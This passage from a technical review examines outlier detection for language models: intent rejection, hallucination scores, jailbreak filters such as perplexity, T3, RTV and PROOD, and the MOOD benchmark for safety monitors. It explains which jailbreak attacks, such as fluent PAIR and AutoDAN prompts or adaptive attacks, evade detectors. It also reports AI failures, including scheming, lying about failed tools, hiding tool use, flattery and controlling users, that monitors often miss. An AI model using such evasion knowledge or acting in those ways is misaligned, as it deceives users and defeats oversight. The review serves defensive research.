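The ratio needs no labels, and on SNIPS it did better than the detector that used them. On CLINC150, it accepted 38.4% of the OOD requests at the usual threshold, while the distance accepted 9.2%. Label-free detection with RoBERTa had also done worse than detection with labels on this dataset.

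Like the relative distance, the likelihood ratio can miss abnormal text that is improbable under both models. On text-message spam, with the model fine-tuned only on legitimate messages, the likelihood alone had an AUROC of 96.0% and the ratio 86.6%. Spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, and these words are improbable under both the fine-tuned and base models, so their effects on the ratio largely cancel. On the Enron emails the result reversed, with 72.1% for the likelihood and 99.1% for the ratio. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues replaced the base model with one fine-tuned on examples of spam, the ratio reached 100% on text messages, but this method requires knowing in advance what kind of abnormal text to expect.

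Unfamiliar questions to a specialized model are hard to detect because they are short. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, calculated a percentage and answered 30. With competition mathematics as the normal data and general-knowledge questions from SQuAD as OOD, the ratio on the question alone had an AUROC of 21.4%. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues therefore let the model answer first and computed the ratio on the answer, which gave 63.8%. Scoring the answer given the question raised this to 73.9%, but for a legal model facing the same SQuAD questions, that method gave only 39.2%, compared with 90.8% for the answer alone. The answer alone is the safer choice because it never did worse than guessing.

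### Out-of-distribution scores for hallucinations

A model can also make mistakes on familiar questions. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat each next-token prediction as a classification and apply OOD scores to it. The final layer computes a logit $w_v^\top z + b_v$ for each token $v$ from the features $z$, just as a classifier does for each class.

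One of their scores measures how far $z$ would have to move before another token took the lead. If $\hat c$ is the top token and $c$ an alternative, the distance to the boundary between them is

$$D(z, c) = \frac{(w_{\hat c} - w_c)^\top z + b_{\hat c} - b_c}{\|w_{\hat c} - w_c\|}$$

The numerator is the top logit's lead over the alternative's logit. A lead of 2 means a distance of 0.5 if the two weight vectors are 4 apart, but a distance of 2 if they are 1 apart. The detector divides this distance by how far $z$ is from the training mean, averages the result over the most probable alternatives and then over all generated tokens, and flags the answer if the final average is low.

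Only the developer can compute the training mean, so Liu, Pourreza and colleagues instead use the point where the logits differ least from one another. They calculate this point from the final layer's weights, and it is the origin if that layer has no bias terms. Averaging over only the top-ranked alternatives makes little difference. On one dataset, the AUROC was 68.2% with the whole vocabulary and 69.2% with the top 1,000 tokens.

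They tested two models from 2024 on questions that require common sense (CSQA) or arithmetic (GSM8K and AQuA), counting every incorrect answer as a hallucination. SelfCheckGPT, one of the rival methods, generates several answers and checks them for contradictions. The table shows AUROCs.

| Model and score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity | 63.2% | 69.6% | 72.9% |
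| Llama 3.2 3B, SelfCheckGPT | 64.2% | 74.3% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, boundary distance | 69.2% | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, perplexity | 61.9% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SelfCheckGPT | 60.2% | 76.2% | 70.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, boundary distance | 72.5% | 77.2% | 78.2% |

The boundary distance performs better in each comparison and adds only about 2% to the time per token, while the competing method needs several answers. But an AUROC between 69% and 78% would still mean many missed errors or many false alarms. The advantage can also shrink on trivia questions, where answers are only a few tokens long and there are few values to average.

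In classifier terms, this is closer to detecting misclassified inputs than to detecting OOD ones, because the questions are ordinary and the score measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. The score would not flag a false fact that the model has learned confidently.

### Prompting a model to reject unknown intents

Another method describes the known intents in a prompt and has the model classify each request, rather than computing a score from the model's features or probabilities. Sali and Toraman (2025) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Navigating the Unknown*. They presented each intent as a tool the model could call and added a tool named "fallback" for requests that fit none of the intents. Some prompts gave only the names of the intents, and others added example requests.

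They also built a hybrid in which a small classifier picks the most likely intent and GPT-4o, given examples of that intent, accepts or rejects the choice. The prompt has neutral, deliberately skeptical, and contrastive versions, and the contrastive one adds examples from the classifier's second and third choices. The table gives F1 for detecting OOD requests when half the intents are unknown. The last column shows results on their own set of real banking requests.

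| Method | CLINC150 | Banking77 | Real banking requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, confidence threshold | 70.4% | 61.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o, intent names only | 84.5% | 71.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o, ten examples per intent | 90.6% | 68.9% | 86.9% |
| Hybrid, neutral prompt | 96.2% | 75.0% | 86.6% |
| Hybrid, skeptical prompt | 93.6% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Hybrid, contrastive prompt | 95.7% | 80.2% | 88.5% |

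The hybrid works well because GPT-4o has to check only one intent instead of choosing among dozens. When Sali and Toraman increased the known intents of CLINC150 from 37 to 112, the share of OOD requests caught fell from 91.0% to 78.1% with the full list and examples in the prompt, but only from 97.9% to 94.9% with the neutral hybrid. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash benefited even more, catching 54.8% of the OOD requests in CLINC150 from intent names alone and 96.5% in the hybrid.

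The comparison with the small classifier somewhat overstates the advantage of prompting. The classifier flags a request when its top predicted probability is below a fixed 90%, and a different threshold or a distance score might have done better. CLINC150 and Banking77 had also been public for years, so GPT-4o may have seen them in training. The results on private data do not have this problem, and the gains are smaller there.

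A prompt has no threshold to adjust, so users have to change its wording to make detection stricter or looser. On Banking77, switching from the neutral to the skeptical prompt raised the share of OOD requests caught from 62.7% to 84.0% and lowered the F1 on known intents from 93.0% to 89.7%. Users can't set such a prompt to accept exactly 95% of normal requests, as they can with a numerical score.

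The hybrid also sends every request to the large model, even those that are easy for the classifier. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) instead calls a fine-tuned large model only when the intent classifier is uncertain. However, if the classifier confidently assigns an unknown request to a known intent, that request never reaches the large model.

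## Treating jailbreak and harmful prompts as outliers

A general-purpose chatbot has no list of intents to check requests against, but its developer can collect thousands of acceptable prompts and train an outlier detector to flag any prompt that doesn't resemble them. Most safety filters, such as guard models, instead learn from examples labeled safe or unsafe, and they can miss a kind of attack that their training data did not contain. This is a particular problem with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, because people keep inventing new ones.

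The outlier approach can misclassify prompts because it assumes that harmful ones are unusual and acceptable ones are not. The harmless Swahili conversations mentioned earlier looked unusual, and a request for help with a scam may be an ordinary English sentence.

### Perplexity filters and fluent attacks

The first filters of this kind were developed in response to GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a 2023 attack that uses an automatic search to choose a short string of tokens and appends it to a harmful request. The string usually looks like gibberish. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) found that prompts containing these strings had extremely high perplexity under GPT-2. However, false alarms were a problem when the filter was tested on a broad range of ordinary prompts.

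Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two filters on five chatbots. One used the perplexity of the whole prompt. The other split the prompt into ten-token chunks and flagged it if any chunk's perplexity was too high, so that a short suffix would not go undetected in a long fluent request. At most 1% of the prompts from the GCG attack passed the first filter, and none passed the second. The filters also flagged 6.3% and 8.9% of ordinary instructions on average, and just over 16% in the worst case. Jain and colleagues considered this too many for a filter that blocks prompts outright, but thought a filter could instead pass suspicious prompts on to other defenses.

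Each threshold was set at the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so none of those requests could trigger the filter. The filter detected gibberish suffixes, but it flagged ordinary instructions more often than harmful ones without a suffix.

An attack that reads like normal text avoids a perplexity filter because its perplexity is low. In 2023, such attacks were hard to produce automatically. When Jain and colleagues made the search for attacks also favor low perplexity, the attack lost most of its effect, though they left open whether better search methods would change that. Later attacks were more fluent. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that an attack called BEAST raised the average perplexity of only 9 out of 21 texts, and that perplexity varied so much between normal texts that any threshold would cause many errors.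 *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested attacks hidden in emails that an assistant reads, and found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable attacks but poorly against readable ones.

### How Trust The Typical scores a prompt

A detector that compares meanings might still catch a fluent attack. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes T3, a method that learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. Three sentence encoders each turn a prompt into a unit vector. For each encoder, T3 compares the prompt with its neighbors in four ways.

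T3 draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, just large enough to contain that prompt's $k$ nearest neighbors in the reference set. It draws a similar ball around the new prompt, just large enough to contain its $k$ nearest neighbors among the other new prompts.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the new prompt lies in at least one reference prompt's ball |
| Density | How many reference balls contain the new prompt |
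| Recall | The share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's ball |
| Coverage | Whether the new prompt's ball contains any reference prompt |

The three encoders give 12 numbers in all. T3 uses either a one-class support vector machine (SVM) or a mixture of Gaussians to learn which combinations are normal, and flags prompts that fit poorly.

Recall and coverage depend on which other prompts arrive at the same time. If a harmful prompt arrives with many similar ones, the ball reaching its nearest neighbors is small and probably contains no safe reference prompt. If it arrives among ordinary prompts, the ball is larger and may contain several. In an ablation on four test sets, T3 had an FPR95 of 0.1% to 1.6% with all four measures, but 21% to 35% with only precision and density, which don't use the other new prompts. A real service receives mostly harmless prompts, so T3's FPR95 there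 could be closer to the 21% to 35% range.

### Results against trained safety classifiers

Ganguly and colleagues describe their FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. But their numbers fit the usual definition, the share of harmful prompts accepted when 95% of safe ones pass. For example, the 15.77% reported for AdvBench matches 82 of its 520 harmful prompts. The paper's large reductions in "false positives" are therefore reductions in missed harmful prompts, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%. If most traffic is harmless, even that rate could produce more false flags than correct ones.

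The table gives the FPR95 of T3 and two guard models. OffensEval contains tweets, Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, and the other sets contain harmful requests.

| Test set | T3, one-class SVM | T3, Gaussian mixture | PolyGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 2.5% | 53.2% | 70.0% |
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 20.8% | 54.5% | 82.1% |
| AdvBench | 17.3% | 15.8% | 66.5% | 75.0% |
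| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 53.6% | 72.0% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 67.0% | 64.5% | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails | 87.6% | 78.5% | 72.7% | 93.7% |

T3 does best on offensive tweets and comments. Its results on harmful requests are mixed, and a guard model outperforms it on both HarmBench and BeaverTails. On BeaverTails, DuoGuard had an AUROC of 85.3%, while T3 reached at most 72.8%. The comparison also disadvantages some guard models, because they give only a few distinct verdicts, which the researchers had to convert into scores.

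T3 beat every rival on another dataset, WildGuardMix, with an AUROC of 88.8% compared with PolyGuard's 78.4%. But Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt in this dataset as harmful if it was either labeled harmful or written in an adversarial style. A guard model that correctly accepted a harmless prompt written in that style would therefore get a lower score.

### Harmful prompts can look ordinary

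The same experiments contain the clearest evidence against the premise that harmful prompts are outliers. Ganguly and colleagues applied a plain Mahalanobis distance to sentence vectors and got an AUROC of 27.2% on AdvBench, 25.2% on BeaverTails and 22.4% on MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests. These figures are far below chance, so harmful prompts were usually closer to the center of the safe prompts than other safe prompts were. One likely reason is that these benchmarks contain short, uniform requests, while the safe prompts range from trivia to long passages of text.

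Despite this, T3 reached an AUROC of about 96% on AdvBench. AdvBench contains many nearly identical requests, so each one has very close neighbors among the new prompts. Recall and coverage may be detecting this closeness. If so, T3 would do worse on the same requests arriving one at a time.

Ganguly and colleagues also tested the methods on pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF, treating the response people preferred as safe and the one they rejected as harmful. No method did much better than guessing. The two responses in a pair often differed by only a few words, and some of the "safe" ones contained profanity. Ganguly and colleagues reasonably blame the choice of reference data, but a developer who collects real conversations will face the same difficulty.

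T3 did better on 46 jailbreaks that disguise harmful requests as students' questions, missing only two at the usual threshold. But the safe prompts were general instructions from the Dolly dataset, so T3 may have flagged the jailbreaks for their style rather than their harmful content. Including genuine study questions in the same style among the safe prompts would have settled this.

### Harmless prompts can look unusual

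That gap also affects the claims about transfer. Ganguly and colleagues report that T3, fitted only to general English prompts, had an FPR95 below 1% on harmful prompts about programming and human resources. Across 14 languages, the SVM version's AUROC on toxic prompts was between 97.7% and 98.2%, while DuoGuard's ranged from 82.5% in Russian to over 99% in French.

In these tests, the harmful prompts came from the specialized or foreign-language datasets, but the safe ones came from the general collection. A detector that flagged every Japanese prompt would have done just as well on the Japanese test. T3 probably detects more than the language of a prompt, because it also did well in English, where the harmful and safe prompts were in the same language. But its false-alarm rate on harmless Japanese prompts is unknown, and the Mahalanobis distance's reaction to harmless Swahili in Feng and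 colleagues' experiment is a reason to measure it.

OR-Bench comes closer to a proper test because it includes safe prompts on sensitive subjects that chatbots often refuse. T3 with the Gaussian mixture missed 22.2% of the benchmark's toxic prompts, while Llama Guard 3 missed 14.8%. However, Ganguly and colleagues had fitted T3 to 3,500 of OR-Bench's safe prompts, so the result shows that a detector can learn to accept borderline prompts from thousands of examples, but not how many a detector fitted to everyday instructions would flag.

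### A distance based on refusal

A detector can check whether the model's tendency to refuse behaves unusually, rather than whether the prompt is unusual in general. Derya and Sunar (2026) take this approach in *Revisiting JBShield*. They show that JBShield, an earlier defense that monitors a model's internal vectors, fails against adaptive attacks, and they propose a replacement called representation trajectory verification (RTV).

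RTV starts from the *refusal direction*, the difference between a layer's average vectors for harmless and harmful prompts. With $r_\ell$ for this direction at layer $\ell$ and $h_\ell^{(p)}(x)$ for the vector of token $p$, each feature is a cosine:

$$F_{\ell,p}(x) = \cos\big(r_\ell, h_\ell^{(p)}(x)\big)$$

Derya and Sunar use three layers of Llama 3 8B (18, 25 and 32) and the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives 15 features instead of thousands. They fit one Gaussian to 100 harmless prompts and another to 100 plainly harmful ones. Each Gaussian has its own covariance, which they estimate with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. The score is the smaller of the two Mahalanobis distances:

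$$M(x) = \min\big(d_{\text{harmless}}(x),\, d_{\text{harmful}}(x)\big)$$

A plainly harmful request therefore counts as *normal*. The model should refuse it without help, so RTV flags only prompts that resemble neither group. This avoids part of the problem of harmful prompts that look ordinary, but only if the model reliably refuses plainly harmful requests.

The table shows the share of jailbreaks each method detected, with 50 prompts per attack. JBShield learned from 30 examples of each attack and needed the attack type to be specified, whereas RTV was given no attack examples.

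| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected from real users | 91% | 96% |
| GCG (gibberish suffix) | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN (readable text found by search) | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR (fluent text rewritten by a language model) | 77% | 58% |
| Translation into Zulu | 99% | 100% |
| Base64 encoding | 97% | 100% |

RTV also caught every prompt from three other attacks. Like the perplexity filters, it was least effective against the most natural-sounding attack, PAIR. Derya and Sunar explain that PAIR's prompts produce features close to those of harmless prompts.

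The perfect results on Zulu and Base64 lack a control. The harmless test prompts were ordinary English instructions, so the test did not measure whether RTV would also flag a harmless question in Zulu.

RTV detected all 164 prompts from the adaptive attack that had defeated JBShield, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 81.1% of them. An attack designed against RTV with full knowledge of the detector succeeded on 7% of prompts and took about 13 times as many steps. These results are encouraging, but they come from one model and one family of attacks. Derya and Sunar also set the detection threshold using the same 200 prompts they use to fit the Gaussians, so the false-alarm rate on new prompts could exceed the intended 5%.

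### Scoring the response as well as the prompt

Some prompts are ambiguous on their own. A question about how to "kill a child" may concern violence or a child process in an operating system, and the model's response usually makes clear which. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) therefore scores the prompt and response together.

The user first names a category, such as "harmful or illegal". Llama 3 writes 200 prompts that fit it and 200 that do not, and then answers all of them. An encoder turns each prompt and each response into a vector of $d$ numbers, and PROOD joins the two into one vector $z$. It fits one Gaussian to the pairs in the category and another to the rest, and scores a new pair by the ratio of their densities:

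$$\Lambda(z) = \log p_{\text{in category}}(z) - \log p_{\text{other}}(z)$$

Four hundred examples are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix with millions of entries, so PROOD keeps only the variance of each feature and the covariance between matching features of the prompt and response, and sets all other entries to zero. With the full matrix, the F1 score was zero on all three benchmarks.

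| Method | TrustLLM (unanswerable requests), F1 | OR-Bench, F1 | AdvBench, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.5% | 91.1% | 78.4% |
| COOD, prompt only | 94.3% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| PROOD | 98.7% | 92.7% | 93.4% |

Scoring the response along with the prompt seems to account for most of PROOD's gain over COOD, an earlier detector. Applying COOD's scoring formula to prompts and responses together gave an F1 of 92.2% on AdvBench, close to PROOD's result. But some of the baseline figures cannot be right. Tint lists COOD on AdvBench with an FPR95 of 7.8% and an AUROC of 82.1%, but any detector with that FPR95 must have an AUROC of at least 87.6%.

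PROOD is also closer to a guard model trained on synthetic data than to an outlier detector. It needs a description of the harm in advance, so it lacks the main advantage of modeling only acceptable prompts. Waiting for a response also adds a delay. PROOD limits this delay by updating its score after each new token, and it accepts the prompt-response pair if it has not decided after 20 tokens.

### Monitoring failures absent from the training data

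Public guard models are trained on so many kinds of harm that it is difficult to find one that is new to them, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on a restricted set for their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). The set has about 85,000 conversations, with prompts from HH-RLHF and responses that a language model wrote at different levels of harmfulness. They used another model to search the set for the seven failures in the test. For most failures, it matched fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those matches were mistakes. The underlying models' pretraining data may still have included descriptions of such behavior.

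The earlier comparison of monitors gave only averages, which hide large differences between kinds of failure. Those averages are also higher than the ones below because they include familiar unsafe conversations. The table shows the share of each kind of failure that Gemma 2 9B monitors caught when they flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. For the last column, Feng and colleagues added the other six kinds of failure to the guard model's training data.

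| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | Guard model trained on the other six failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
| Hiding tool use from the user | 2.8% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
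| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Average of the seven failures | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

Outlier scores helped most with detecting jailbreaks. Perplexity did little to detect deception about tools because a false report of success takes up only a few words of a long conversation, whereas many of the words in a flattering response are surprising.

Feng and colleagues stress that a small guard model with outlier scores can match a much larger one without them. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter model with both scores caught an average of 29.9% across the seven failures, compared with 28.5% for the 32-billion model alone. The result did not hold for Gemma 2, where the smallest model with both scores caught 27.4% and the largest alone caught 32.9%. The benefit also depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. When the monitor flagged 2% of familiar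 safe conversations, adding the Mahalanobis distance to the 9-billion Gemma guard model raised average detection by about 12 percentage points, in an average that also included familiar unsafe conversations. At 0.5%, the gain was only about one point.

Another option was to ask an instruction-following model how certain it was that a conversation met a set of written principles. Combined with the guard model, this score caught the seven failures at an average rate of 34.0% and flagged 1.1% of the harmless Swahili conversations. The combination detected fewer failures than the distance did, but it was nearly as good as the guard model at not flagging harmless conversations in unfamiliar languages.

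More varied training data raised the average more than the outlier scores did. Some of that gain comes from similarities between the failures, since training on one kind of deception about tools helps with the other. Feng and colleagues checked for this by comparing each guard model in the last column with a group of models, each trained on one of the other failures. The single model with varied training did much better than the group on scheming and hidden tool use. It did worse on jailbreaks, catching 61.2% while the group caught 68.6%. The two were about equal on flattery.
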